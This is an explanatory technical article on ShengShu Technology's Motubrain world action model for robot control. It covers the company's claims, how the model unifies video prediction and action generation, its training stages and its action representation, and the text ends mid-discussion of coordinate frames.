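# Motubrain, ShengShu Technology's world action model for robots

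## What ShengShu announced, and the ideas behind it

ShengShu Technology, a Beijing company best known for the video generator Vidu, announced Motubrain, a neural network for controlling robots, on 29 April 2026. Given a camera image and a written instruction, Motubrain predicts both what the robot's cameras will record over the next few moments and how the robot should move. Researchers call a model trained to predict these two things together a world action model (WAM).

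ShengShu Technology's press release, *ShengShu unveils Motubrain world action model for robotics* (2026), presents Motubrain as a single replacement for the task-specific systems that run most robots. It reports a score of 63.77 out of 100 on WorldArena, a benchmark that grades the video a model predicts, and an average of 96.0 on RoboTwin 2.0, which measures how often a simulated two-armed robot completes 50 set tasks. The subheading says Motubrain tops "two global benchmarks", but the text below it describes the model only as "ranking highly" on both. The Motubrain Team's technical report, *Motubrain* (2026), ranks the model first in both of its comparisons, which gives the stronger claim some support.

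Most of the release covers four claims, each under a slogan beginning "One Brain". ShengShu claims that one model can handle a wide range of tasks, and that its success rate rises as engineers add more tasks. That rise would be notable if the claim holds, because tasks trained together often interfere with one another.

The company also describes Motubrain as a universal brain that ends the pattern of "one robot, one model", which is somewhat overstated. According to the *Motubrain* report, the model adapts to a new humanoid after further training on 50 to 100 recorded demonstrations from that robot, and the cross-robot part of its training data came only from two-armed machines. Adapting a model with so few demonstrations would still be valuable to a robot maker, but it is far from software that runs on any robot without further training.

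ShengShu also says Motubrain can handle tasks of up to 10 "atomic actions", which it defines as the smallest units of movement, compared with 2 or 3 for typical systems. A robot pouring a drink might reach for the bottle, grip it, lift it, carry it to the glass, tilt it, straighten it and set it down, which is roughly seven actions. Someone else could count four or fifteen, so the figure of 10 is hard to compare with anyone else's.

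ShengShu's remaining claim is that Motubrain forecasts how the scene will change while it chooses the robot's actions. In the company's real-world tests, a robot scooped again when its ladle came up empty, although its training data contained no retries. ShengShu credits the forecasting for this behavior.

ShengShu says all this is "operational" and that several leading robotics companies already use Motubrain in robot training programs, on hardware in industrial, commercial and home environments. It doesn't name those companies or say how many robots are involved. It does name three partners helping to develop the technology: SimpleAI, Anyverse Dynamics and Astribot, which makes the S1 robot. The joint work covers data collection and hardware as well as the model.

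### The company

Jun Zhu, a machine-learning researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded ShengShu in March 2023 and is its chief scientist. Liu (2026) reports in *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录* that he is also vice-dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Much of the company's core team comes from the same institute. The chief executive, Luo Yihang, joined in March 2025 from ByteDance's cloud business, where he ran a line of AI applications.

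ShengShu made video models before it made Motubrain. It launched Vidu in April 2024, becoming the first Chinese company to release a video generation model, according to Business Recorder's *Chinese startup ShengShu raises $293 million to advance artificial general intelligence* (2026). Vidu competed with Sora, which OpenAI has since discontinued. Vidu Q3, the current version in spring 2026, generates clips of up to 16 seconds with matching sound.

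On 10 April 2026, nineteen days before the Motubrain announcement, ShengShu disclosed a funding round of about 2 billion yuan ($293 million) led by Alibaba Cloud. Dou (2026), in *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser*, identifies it as the company's Series B and lists the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund, TAL Education Group, Luminous Ventures and Baidu's venture arm among the other investors. The money is for a "general world model", a system meant to link the digital and physical worlds. Business Recorder noted that ShengShu gave no date for selling one. On 6 July the company announced a further $500 million in funding.

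Zhu argues that video records time, motion, cause and physical behavior on a scale that no other data matches, and that a network that can generate video has learned a good deal about how objects behave. Motubrain's training therefore starts from the weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) of Vidu, ShengShu's video model.

### VLAs, world models and inverse dynamics

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot, with cameras on its head and wrists, to pour a drink from a bottle into a glass. Software has to turn the instruction and the camera images into arm movements, and keep doing so as the scene changes.

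The dominant approach is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions, usually without predicting any future images. In the notation of probability, a VLA learns

p(next actions | current image, instruction)

where the bar means "given". Engineers build a VLA on top of a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures, and then train it on recordings of robots at work. One well-known example is π0.5 ("pi-0.5"), from the American company Physical Intelligence. The captioned pictures give it a broad vocabulary. Asked for "the tall glass", it can pick out the tall glass, even one that never appeared in a robot recording.

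The Motubrain Team argues in its *Motubrain* report that VLAs, because they learn mostly from static images and text, drift toward "a superficial imitation of behaviors" without learning much about how a scene changes over time. A photograph of a half-full glass, for example, shows almost nothing about how quickly the level rises as the wrist tilts, or how liquid keeps flowing for a moment after the bottle starts to come upright.

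A VLA could still learn the dynamics of pouring from robot recordings, since they are moving sequences, and VLAs do complete most of the simulated tasks in RoboTwin. But these recordings take a lot of work to make. A VLA needs images, an instruction and the robot's actions, all aligned in time, and usually a person has to steer the arms to produce them. Videos of people pouring drinks are already plentiful on the web.

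A world model can draw on that supply. It predicts how a scene will change, here as video, given the actions taken:

p(future images | current image, actions)

Given the picture of the counter and a planned 40-degree tilt of the wrist, the world model returns a short video in which the glass fills or overflows. Video generators are a good starting point for world models because they have already had to learn similar regularities, such as that the glass still exists when a hand passes in front of it, that liquid falls, and that a bottle moves with the fingers gripping it. But a world model only predicts the result of a movement, so something else must propose the movement.

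Inverse dynamics runs the other way. It means working out which actions led from one image to the next:

p(actions | images before, during and after)

An inverse dynamics model estimates the robot's movement between two frames, such as the wrist rotation between a frame with the bottle upright and one with it tilted. It doesn't need an instruction or any information about the task. It can be trained on any footage of the robot with its movements logged, even if the arms move aimlessly.

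### Tokens, latents and denoising

Like most current models of this kind, Motubrain is a transformer, a type of network that processes all its data as tokens. A token is a list of numbers that represents one small piece of the input or output. In Motubrain, a text token represents a fragment of the instruction, a video token represents a patch of the picture at a given time, and an action token represents one robot movement in a planned sequence.

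Tokens exchange information through attention. From each token the network computes three further lists of numbers, which researchers call its query, key and value. To update token i, the network compares that token's query with the key of every token j that is available to it, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / (sum of the same expression over all available tokens)

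Here qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well the query and key match, and d is the length of the lists. The network then multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to revise token i. When the robot pours, the action token for "tilt the wrist two seconds from now" might put a lot of weight on the patches that show the bottle's neck and the rim of the glass, and hardly any on those that show the wall behind. Engineers can also prevent one token from drawing on another by setting the weight to zero, and much of Motubrain's design involves deciding which tokens may draw on which.

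Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons, and even a few seconds of video contain millions of pixels. Motubrain therefore works on latents, a compressed numerical form of the video frames, instead of directly on pixels. A separate network taken from Vidu, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses several consecutive frames into a single latent frame, and a matching decoder can turn latents back into viewable pictures. This compression loses some detail, which could matter for something as thin as a stream of water.

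The network then generates what comes next by denoising. It starts from random numbers and refines them over a series of steps until they form a plausible video or movement. Diffusion models made this technique popular for images. Motubrain uses flow matching, a closely related method, to generate both video and actions.

Training by flow matching works as follows. Take a clean recording x from the data, draw some random noise ε, choose a number t between 0 and 1, and blend the two:

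blend = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

The network receives only the blend, t, and any available context, such as the current image and the instruction. It predicts the direction from clean data to noise, the "velocity" ε − x, and training minimizes the squared error of that prediction. To generate new data, the network starts with pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted velocity until t reaches 0.

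For example, suppose the correct wrist tilt is 0.4 on some scale and the random starting value is 1.4. The velocity is the difference, 1.0. Subtracting a tenth of it in each of ten steps brings 1.4 down to 0.4.

Generation takes many denoising steps because the network can't predict the result perfectly in one. At the start, many futures fit the noise equally well. For example, the robot could carry the bottle around the left or right side of a bowl, but a network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the two routes, which runs straight into the bowl. As the noise decreases, one route becomes more likely and the predictions become more precise. Each step is a full pass through a large network, so the robot has to wait for the result.

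### Vidar and the two-stage method

An obvious way to build a robot controller is to combine these parts. Starting from what the cameras show now, a video generator generates a video of the drink being poured. An inverse dynamics model then infers the arm movements that would produce what the video shows. Several groups, including ShengShu, built systems this way.

ShengShu's version was Vidar, short for "video diffusion for action reasoning", which the company launched on 7 August 2025. The Robot Report's *ShengShu Technology launches Vidar multi-view physical AI training model* (2025) describes two separate stages. In the first, ShengShu trained a video model on a large body of general video and a smaller body of robot video. In the second, a model called AnyPos converted the predicted video into motor commands. AnyPos was task-agnostic. The same conversion worked for pouring, folding or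 stacking because all the knowledge of the task was in the video.

ShengShu promoted Vidar mainly on how little robot data it needed. The company said Vidar could generalize from 20 minutes of it, between 1/80 and 1/1,200 of what leading models such as π0.5 and RDT needed, which implies roughly 27 to 400 hours for those models. These are the company's own numbers, but the reasoning behind them is sound. If the generator has already learned from web video what pouring looks like, it only needs robot data to learn what this particular robot looks like and how its arms move.

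The company told The Robot Report that Vidar was built on Vidu, but the work described in the research paper, *Vidar* (2025), also involved other video models. The accompanying code includes Tencent's HunyuanVideo, and the researchers also used Wan2.2, an openly available model from Alibaba. The two-stage method evidently did not depend on any one video generator, and ShengShu promoted this kind of modularity as a strength. It said that separating perception from control made the system faster to train and easier to move between robots.

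Less than nine months later, Zhu argued the reverse in the Motubrain release. He said general world models should not be "stitched-together modules" and called for a unified architecture.

What had gone wrong with the modules? In theory, nothing. The rules of probability allow any joint prediction to be split in two:

p(video, actions | image, instruction) = p(video | image, instruction) × p(actions | video, image, instruction)

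The two-stage method follows this formula closely, except that it drops the instruction from the last term, on the reasonable assumption that the video already shows what the arms did. The problem is that the inverse dynamics model is trained on real footage but, in use, receives only one generated guess at the future video.

In the pouring example, suppose the generated glass drifts a few millimeters to the left with each second of video, an error few viewers would notice. After several seconds, the video shows the bottle pouring into a glass two centimeters from where the real one stands. The inverse dynamics model correctly recovers the wrist movement from the video, so the robot pours the drink onto the counter. The second stage can't catch the mistake because it has no information about the goal of filling a glass. The *Motubrain* report identifies this accumulation of video errors as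 the critical drawback of the two-stage method.

A world action model puts both jobs into one network and trains them together. Video tokens and action tokens start as noise, and the network denoises them together, with attention between the two. The action tokens can also draw on the real current image and the instruction, so they don't depend only on the predicted video. That video can still be wrong, and a network that badly misjudges where the glass will be can still miss it. The Motubrain Team says joint prediction "avoids the cascading errors", which is a stronger claim than the argument supports. The team's RoboTwin comparison also leaves out Vidar, so it doesn't show how much combining the two jobs helped.

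The team's other argument for merging, and perhaps the more important one, is that a world action model can learn something from incomplete recordings, whereas a VLA needs recordings that include images, instructions and actions. Film of a person pouring tea can train the video side, even though it records no robot actions. Logs of a robot moving its arms without an instruction can train the link between movement and image. The team considers learning from such mixed data under one training recipe to be the core source of the model's intelligence.

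ShengShu did not invent the category, although its release calls the company's work on generative video for robotics "an industry first". The technical report cites several earlier world action models from other groups, among them LingBot-VA and DreamZero, and borrows techniques from both. It also builds on the company's own previous attempt. The sequence of ShengShu's robot models so far is short, and the names alternate in a confusing way:

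- July–August 2025: Vidar, with separate models for video and for actions.
- December 2025: Motus, which ShengShu released with Tsinghua and made open source. *Motus* (2025) combines video generation, world modeling, inverse dynamics and robot control in one framework.
- 29 April 2026: Motubrain.
- 12 September 2026: Motus2, a model for dexterous manipulation that refines its actions with touch, according to TMTPost's *生数科技发布面向灵巧操作的通用世界模型Motus2*. ShengShu Technology (2026) followed with an English announcement on 14 September.
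- Late November 2026: Motubrain 2.0, a model with 20 billion parameters that, as Leiphone's *直播 25 天训出一个模型，五项登顶，一群 00 后的 Physical AI 实验* recounts, ShengShu pretrained in public on a 25-day livestream.

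## One network for text, video and action

Motubrain starts each prediction with four groups of tokens. In the pouring example, they represent the instruction, the current camera images, the video of the next few moments, and the robot's actions over the same period. The future video and the actions start as noise.

The current image takes the place of the first latent frame in the video. The network doesn't denoise this frame and uses it as context for the frames that follow, much as a commercial video generator uses a still photograph that it animates. The robot uses only the actions, not the finished video. The actions go to its controller, and each one sets the position and rotation of a gripper and how far it is open.

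Video and actions run at different rates. The VAE packs τ consecutive video frames into one latent frame, and the robot performs f actions per video frame, so

actions per latent frame = f × τ

On RoboTwin the team used 5 video frames and 10 actions per second, so f is 2. The *Motubrain* report doesn't give τ, but at a typical value of 4, each latent frame would cover 0.8 seconds and eight actions. The arms would get fairly fine-grained commands while the network processed only 1.25 latent frames per second from each camera.

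### Separate noise levels for video and actions

Motubrain combines video and actions using UniDiffuser, a method that Bao, Nie and colleagues (2023) introduced for pictures and captions in *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale*. Two of them, Fan Bao and Jun Zhu, listed ShengShu as an affiliation on that paper and later advised the Motubrain team.

UniDiffuser gives each kind of data its own noise level, whereas an ordinary diffusion model makes all the data equally noisy at any given step. At level zero the network receives the real data and can rely on it, while at the maximum level it receives pure noise, which the best prediction ignores. With pictures and captions, this allowed a single network to caption a picture, draw a picture for a caption, or generate a matching pair from noise. The older approach learned only how pictures and captions occur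 together, then worked out the rest by repeated sampling, which Bao and colleagues considered too computationally demanding at scale.

Motubrain applies the same idea to video and actions. For each training example, it draws two noise levels independently, t_v for the video and t_a for the actions, and blends each kind of data with its own random noise, ε_v or ε_a, as in ordinary flow matching. The network receives both blends, both noise levels, the current image and the instruction. It predicts two velocities at once, and training minimizes

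loss = λ_v·‖predicted video velocity − (ε_v − video)‖² + λ_a·‖predicted action velocity − (ε_a − actions)‖²

where λ_v and λ_a set how much each error counts. The *Motubrain* report specifies a squared error against a "velocity" target without writing the target out. The form here, noise minus data, comes from *Motus*, which counts the two errors equally.

Suppose training draws t_v = 0.9 and t_a = 0.1 for a recording of the pour. The video is nearly all noise but the wrist movements are almost intact, so the network has to infer from the movements what the video probably showed. If the levels are swapped, it has to recover the movements from a fairly clear video. Over millions of draws, training covers every combination. Drawing the levels independently makes each training update slightly more erratic, but Bao and colleagues did not find that it slowed learning.

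Once training is over, the user chooses what to predict by choosing how the two noise levels change. Imagine a square with t_v along one side and t_a along the other. Pure noise sits at one corner, and finished video and actions sit at the opposite corner. The five prediction modes are the four edges of the square and the diagonal between those two corners:

| Mode | What the network predicts | Future video | Actions |
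|---|---|---|---|
| VLA | p(actions ∣ current image, instruction) | left as noise (t_v = 1) | denoised (t_a from 1 to 0) |
| World model | p(future images ∣ current image, actions) | denoised (t_v from 1 to 0) | clean (t_a = 0) |
| Inverse dynamics | p(actions ∣ current image, future images) | clean (t_v = 0) | denoised (t_a from 1 to 0) |
| Video generation | p(future images ∣ current image, instruction) | denoised (t_v from 1 to 0) | left as noise (t_a = 1) |
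| Joint prediction | p(future images, actions ∣ current image, instruction) | denoised (t_v from 1 to 0) | denoised (t_a from 1 to 0) |

The current image stays free of noise in all five modes. The formulas for the world model and inverse dynamics omit the instruction, but the step-by-step procedures in *Motus* give it to the network in every mode.

Vidar first generates a video, then uses inverse dynamics to infer the actions from it. These two stages follow two edges of the square, and a UniDiffuser model could do both with one set of weights. Joint prediction follows the diagonal instead. It denoises the video and the arms' actions together, so they can influence each other from the first step, while both are still rough.

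*Motus* has the most direct test of whether generating future video along with actions helps the robot. On RoboTwin's randomized scenes, the same trained model completed 87.0% of attempts in joint mode, which generates both, and 83.9% in VLA mode, which leaves the future video as noise. With 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks, a gap of three points is unlikely to be luck. It suggests that generating the video helps the robot act, even though the robot never uses the pictures.

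The evidence for the other modes is weaker. In inverse dynamics mode, Motus recovered actions with a mean squared error of 0.014, against 0.044 and 0.122 for two networks the researchers trained for comparison. According to *Motus*, however, those two networks received only the current image, while Motus also received the future frames. Recovering a movement is far easier with footage of it, so the comparison doesn't show that Motus is better at inverse dynamics. For the world model mode, the researchers published measures of video quality on two real robots but no results from competing models.

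Motubrain also loses one of the five modes when ShengShu prepares it to control a robot. To save time, both control versions use asymmetric attention, which stops video tokens from drawing on action tokens. The predicted video therefore can't show what the actions would lead to, which is the purpose of a world model. The claim that one network handles all five modes fits the pretrained Motubrain better than the control versions.

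### Three streams

Motubrain uses a Mixture-of-Transformers with three parallel sets of weights, or streams, one each for text, video and actions. The simplest alternative is to put all the tokens through the same weights, as an earlier system, Unified World Models, did with images and actions.

In every layer, each stream has its own feed-forward network, the part of a transformer that processes tokens one at a time. It also has its own matrices for computing queries, keys and values. If token i belongs to stream s and hᵢ is its current list of numbers, then

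qᵢ = W_q^s·hᵢ,  kᵢ = W_k^s·hᵢ,  vᵢ = W_v^s·hᵢ

Each stream has its own matrices, but the queries and keys they produce have the same length, so the attention formula works across streams as it does within one. The model can compare the query from an action token for tilting the wrist with keys from video tokens showing the rim of the glass, from other planned movements and from the word "pour".

Separate weights let engineers start with a trained video generator and add a new action stream to it. The action stream can also be much smaller than the video stream, because a few dozen gripper movements contain far less information than a video of a kitchen. In Motus, the action network has about an eighth as many parameters as the video network. The researchers also argue that separate weights keep one kind of data from interfering with another.

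The video and action streams each end in an output head, a final layer that turns tokens into predicted velocities. The text stream has no output head because the instruction is already known. Its tokens still pass through the layers and take part in attention. If the instruction mentions "the tall glass", the token for "glass" can pick up information from the patches that show that glass, and the action tokens can then use it. Many video generators instead encode the prompt once and use the same text representation throughout.

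The Motubrain Team says the text stream improves the model's understanding of instructions. That is plausible, but none of the model variants in the team's RoboTwin comparison removes the stream, so its contribution is unknown. Because the stream has no output head, Motubrain can't generate text to ask which glass the user meant or explain what it is about to do.

### A bridge in the middle layers

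In Motubrain, video and action tokens attend to each other only in the middle 50% of layers, whereas Motus lets every token attend to every other in every layer. Motubrain processes video and action tokens separately in the bottom 25% and top 25%, so action tokens can get information from the video tokens about the bottle, the glass or the counter only in the middle layers.

The design comes from *HBridge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generation. To connect a language model to an image generator, the researchers started with BAGEL, an existing model whose two halves share attention in every layer. They cut the connections one layer at a time and found that the early and late ones mattered little. Keeping only the middle connections gives the diagram the shape of an H.

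A likely reason is that the first layers of a network deal mostly with details specific to one kind of data. These might be edges and textures for video, and small changes in gripper position for actions. The last layers have to work with such details again to produce an output. The middle layers are more likely to represent facts that matter to both video and actions, such as whether the bottle is above the glass. Wang and colleagues also found that their image generator relied too heavily on superficial features of the prompt when every layer was connected. It produced realistic pictures but missed words such as "taller" or "three".

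They then tested how many layers to disconnect, using a small language model with 24 layers. With every layer connected, the score was 78.2 on DPG-Bench, which measures how well pictures match detailed prompts. Disconnecting six layers at each end raised it to 80.0 and left the middle half connected, the same proportion as in Motubrain. Disconnecting eight at each end lowered the score to 73.5, and disconnecting ten lowered it to 69.1.

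So a well-chosen bridge brought a small gain, much smaller than the loss from one that was too narrow. The best width for text and pictures may not be best for video and gripper movements, and the Motubrain Team reports no tests of other widths. In its one test of the bridge itself, on RoboTwin, the benefit was less than one percentage point.

The bridge also reduces computation, though probably not by much. Ignoring text, full attention makes (V + A)² comparisons per layer for V video tokens and A action tokens. Separate attention makes V² + A², which is 2VA fewer. If there were ten video tokens for every action token, that would remove about 17% of the comparisons in the separated layers, or 8% across the whole network. Most of the comparisons are between video tokens, and the bridge doesn't change those.

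The *Motubrain* report is also unclear about how the network handles text. It states that video and action tokens don't attend to each other in the outer layers, but not whether both can still use the text instruction there.

### Any number of cameras

Motubrain compresses each camera's view separately with the VAE, then joins the tokens from all the views into one sequence. The network needs information about where each token came from, because attention doesn't depend on order. Without position information, shuffling the patches of a picture wouldn't change the attention weights between them.

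Motubrain supplies this information through rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the match between them becomes

score = q · R((n − m)θ)k

where R stands for a rotation by the angle in brackets and θ sets how fast the angle grows. Only the distance n − m matters. Video models use a three-dimensional version, in which separate parts of the query and key encode time, height and width.

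When a robot has several cameras, the top-left patch from the head camera and the top-left patch from a wrist camera would have the same time, height and width coordinates, so the network couldn't tell them apart by position. Motubrain therefore shifts the spatial coordinates of each view by a different amount. To use invented numbers, if each view is 20 patches wide, the head camera could occupy columns 0 to 19, the left wrist 100 to 119 and the right wrist 200 to 219. The time coordinate isn't shifted, so patches that show the same moment still have the same time coordinate across cameras.

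Engineers can add a fourth camera by assigning it another range of positions, without adding new weights to the network. *Motus2*, from the same research group, later used a similar method for a robot with stereo vision, giving the left and right views separate horizontal ranges.

The offsets let the network accept any number of camera views, but they don't guarantee that it can use them well. They distinguish the cameras without describing where each one is or which way it points, so the network has to learn that from recordings. A robot with a camera in an unusual place would probably need more training data.

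Extra cameras also slow the model down. Three views of equal size require nine times as many comparisons between video tokens as one.

### What changed after Motus

Much of this design comes from Motus, a December 2025 model that appeared as a poster at CVPR 2026, a leading computer vision conference. Motus also uses UniDiffuser, flow matching and a Mixture-of-Transformers, and has the same five modes. Motus calls the three parts "experts".

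The video expert is Alibaba's Wan 2.2, with 5.0 billion parameters. The action expert is a new network with 642 million parameters. For language and scene understanding, Motus uses Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model also from Alibaba, with 2.1 billion parameters. Qwen's outputs go into an "understanding expert" with 254 million parameters, which shares attention with the other two experts. Altogether, Motus has about 8 billion parameters. According to the *Motus* code page, the model needs more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, or about 41 if the same machine also encodes the instruction.

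The researchers found that video tokens could greatly outnumber action tokens, and that training then favored video prediction over action prediction, so they used fewer frames. Motus predicts 8 video frames and 48 actions for the next 1.6 seconds, or six actions per frame. On RoboTwin, Motubrain uses two actions per frame.

| | Motus | Motubrain |
|---|---|---|
| Video network | Wan 2.2 | Vidu |
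| Language | Qwen3-VL-2B and an understanding expert | text stream |
| Video and action tokens attend to each other | in every layer | in the middle 50% of layers |
| Several cameras | views joined into one image | views encoded separately, with position offsets |
| Total parameters | about 8 billion | undisclosed |

Changing the video network gives ShengShu control over the most important component. During pretraining, Motubrain represents actions as gripper movements in a format shared across robots, whereas Motus learned partly from "latent actions" inferred from the movement of pixels in video.

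The riskiest change may be in how the model handles language. The Motus researchers chose Qwen3-VL because it was good at locating objects and understanding three-dimensional space. Motubrain has no vision-language model, so it has to get those abilities from Vidu and from its own training on robot recordings. This makes the system simpler, and Vidu has presumably learned a lot about objects from generating videos of them. But the team hasn't published a test that compares the two approaches with everything else kept the same.

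ShengShu has not disclosed Motubrain's size. The technical report omits the parameter count, the number of layers and their width. Reading notes on the report, published on the OpenMOSS website in May 2026, list these among the gaps that would make the model hard to reproduce. ShengShu did give a size for Motubrain 2.0, but the first version could be very different.

The missing parameter count makes Motubrain's improvement over Motus harder to interpret. Size alone might account for much of the gain if Motubrain is several times larger, but if the two models are about the same size, the new architecture, the Vidu weights and the training data would account for more of it.

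## What the model was trained on, and in what order

Motubrain learned from four kinds of data, which the Motubrain Team arranges in a pyramid. The most plentiful and least specific kind is at the base, and the scarcest is at the top:

- Internet video, which ShengShu used to train Vidu. It shows people pouring drinks in all sorts of kitchens, mostly filmed by someone standing nearby.
- First-person video of people doing things with their hands. The hands reach into the picture from below, much as a robot's arms appear to the camera on its head.
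- Recordings from many different robots, tasks and scenes. The team used only two-armed robots here. These recordings include the robots' actions.
- Recordings from the target robot, with its own arms, cameras and surroundings.

The team chose this order because robot demonstrations are expensive to make, and it wants the model to learn as much as possible from the cheaper levels first.

Training has more steps than the pyramid suggests, and the robot recordings appear in two of them:

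| Step | Data | Weights that change | Video tokens can attend to action tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidu | internet video | video model | no action tokens |
| Stage 1 | first-person video, two-armed robots | video branch | action branch not trained |
| Stage 2 | two-armed robots | action branch | yes |
| Tuning | target robot | not specified | no |

### Stage 1: video only

The first stage trains the video branch alone. The action branch keeps its random starting weights, and the loss contains only the video error. The aim is to turn a general video generator into one that can predict what happens when two hands or two grippers handle objects.

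There is decent outside evidence that video without recorded actions can help a robot. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DreamZero, NVIDIA's world action model. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved performance on tasks absent from the robot's own training by more than 42% in relative terms. *Ego4WAM* (2026), a study of first-person video for robot learning, uses a network in which video tokens never attend to action tokens, so footage without actions can train the video side without anything standing in for the missing actions. Motubrain gets much the same benefit in stage 1 by leaving out the action branch.

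During this stage the team also spoils some of the input on purpose. With probability 0.5, it replaces the latent z of the current image with

z̃ = s·z + (1 − s)·ε

where ε is random noise and s is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. Otherwise the image stays clean. Here s is the share of the image that survives, so a low s means a lot of noise. If one number in the latent is 2.0 and the noise is −1.0, then s = 0.7 gives 1.1, which is still recognizably positive, and s = 0.3 gives −0.1.

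The technique comes from LingBot-VA, another world action model, which used it to save time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, added noise to the video of past moments and kept between 50% and 100% of the signal. Their action network learned to work from partly denoised video, so the robot could stop denoising early. Motubrain adds more noise and applies it to the current image. Its team says this is meant to make the model robust to imperfect images.

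It's less obvious why adding noise to the latents of the current image would work. That image comes from a real camera, and glare or motion blur doesn't look much like random noise in the latents. The noise may stop the network from relying on fine details of a single frame, which would be useful in a kitchen it wasn't trained on. The *Motubrain* report doesn't compare results with and without the noise.

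The team also drops each extra camera view with probability 0.1 during pre-training. This resembles a fault that a robot might have, such as a wrist camera pressed against a bottle, and it prepares the network for robots with fewer cameras.

### Stage 2: actions, with the video weights frozen

Stage 2 starts with the model from stage 1, freezes the video branch and trains the action branch on recordings from two-armed robots. The loss is now the full weighted sum of the video and action errors, and video and actions each have their own noise level, so this is the first stage to train the network in all five prediction modes. The team chooses the noise levels at random, but skews them so that the video is usually noisier than the actions.

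Motubrain starts its action branch with random weights and freezes the video branch to protect it. A new action branch produces meaningless tokens, and if both branches learned together, the video branch would start adjusting to them. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with LingBot-VA. An action network with random weights disrupted the shared attention and made training slow and unstable, so they built its starting weights by shrinking the video network's weights.

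The report says that stage 2 helps with action prediction and "also improves video prediction". The benefit to action prediction is easy to accept, since action tokens can draw on everything the video branch has learned, but an improvement in video prediction sounds impossible if the video weights can't change.

It is possible, because of the attention between the branches. In the middle layers, each video token i collects

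(sum over video and text tokens of weight × value) + (sum over action tokens j of wᵢⱼ · W_v^a · hⱼ)

where W_v^a is the action stream's value matrix and hⱼ is the current list of numbers for action token j. The action stream also has a key matrix, which influences the weight wᵢⱼ. Both matrices do change in stage 2, so training can reduce the video error by changing what the frozen branch receives. Suppose the action tokens contain an almost clean plan to tilt the wrist by 40 degrees. The action stream can learn to present that plan in a form that pushes the frozen video branch toward a picture of a tilted bottle.

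The gain is probably modest, though. The frozen branch learned its queries in stage 1, without useful action tokens, and can't learn to attend to them in stage 2. When the untrained action tokens first join the attention, they take weight from useful tokens, which should make the video worse. The video loss in stage 2 may partly just undo that decline in quality. The team hasn't published video quality measurements from before and after stage 2, so the net effect is unknown.

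The robot-control versions lose this gain, whatever it is, because their attention is asymmetric. It could help with predicting the result of a given movement, but not with choosing a movement.

A controlled study from Samsung does suggest that the order of training matters. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, trained versions of one model with different combinations of objectives and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and so on. These were the success rates:

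| Training objectives | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 78.0% |
| Actions and video generation | 81.2% |
| All four objectives from the start | about 77.2% |
| Actions and video generation, with the other two added for the last 20% of training | 83.2% |

The two objectives added late in training were inverse dynamics and predicting video from given actions. Adding these harder objectives late increased the benefit of learning from video, while training on all the objectives from the start cancelled it. On RoboCasa-GR1, where the test resembled the training data, training on actions alone worked best, and adding objectives in stages didn't help.

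The Samsung study provides some support for Motubrain's general approach, but not for its particular schedule. The best schedule in the study trained actions from the first step, whereas Motubrain starts with video alone and then introduces all the action-related modes together.

### Ten numbers per arm

Robots from different makers report their movements in different ways, so stage 2 needs a common format. Motubrain describes each action by where the gripper should be, relative to where it was when the camera took the current image.

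Let the gripper's pose at that moment be (p₀, R₀), with p₀ its position and R₀ its rotation. Let the i-th planned action have position pᵢ, rotation Rᵢ and gripper opening gᵢ. The network learns to predict

relative action = (pᵢ − p₀, R₀⁻¹Rᵢ, gᵢ)

The position takes three numbers, the rotation six and the gripper one, which makes ten per arm and 20 for a two-armed robot. The raw recordings give rotations as quaternions, which use only four numbers. But every rotation has two quaternions, q and −q, and a network that minimizes squared error could predict their average, which is zero and describes no rotation. The six-number format, usually the first two columns of the rotation matrix, avoids this problem.

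Suppose the robot has just lifted the bottle, and the gripper is at (0.40, 0.10, 0.30), in meters forward, left and up. It is already tilted 20 degrees about the forward axis. The plan is to move to (0.45, 0.10, 0.38) and tilt to 60 degrees. The position part is

(0.45, 0.10, 0.38) − (0.40, 0.10, 0.30) = (0.05, 0, 0.08)

Both tilts are about the same axis, so the relative rotation is 60 − 20 = 40 degrees. The first two columns of its matrix are (1, 0, 0) and (0, cos 40°, sin 40°). If −1 means a closed gripper, the complete action is

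(0.05, 0, 0.08, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.77, 0.64, −1)

To carry it out, the robot's software adds 0.05 and 0.08 back to the starting position and applies the 40-degree turn to the starting rotation.

Every action in a chunk is measured from the same starting pose. If each one were measured from the action before it, a small early error would shift all the later positions.

The format also suits a network that receives no reading of the arm's pose. The report lists its inputs as the instruction, the current images, and the noisy video and actions. To output absolute coordinates, the network would have to estimate from an image that the gripper is at exactly 0.40 meters. A move of five centimeters forward from the current position is much easier to predict.

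Li and colleagues used a fuller description for LingBot-VA, with 30 numbers for two arms. These include up to seven joint angles per arm, with zeros for any joints a simpler robot lacks. Motubrain leaves out the joint angles, so each robot's own software has to find ones that put the gripper in the right place. This makes different arms easier to combine, but the model can't control where the elbow goes, so it could hit nearby objects, such as glasses on a shelf.

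### Which way is forward?

The formula treats position and rotation differently. A standard relative pose would also rotate the displacement into the gripper's own frame:

R₀⁻¹(pᵢ − p₀)

Motubrain only subtracts. To see what difference this makes, take a second robot whose coordinate axes are turned by some rotation Q compared with the first. For the same physical movement, its software reports positions Qp and rotations QR. The relative rotation comes out the same, because

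(QR₀)⁻¹(QRᵢ) = R₀⁻¹Q⁻¹QRᵢ = R₀⁻¹Rᵢ

but the relative position becomes Q(pᵢ − p₀), which still depends on Q.

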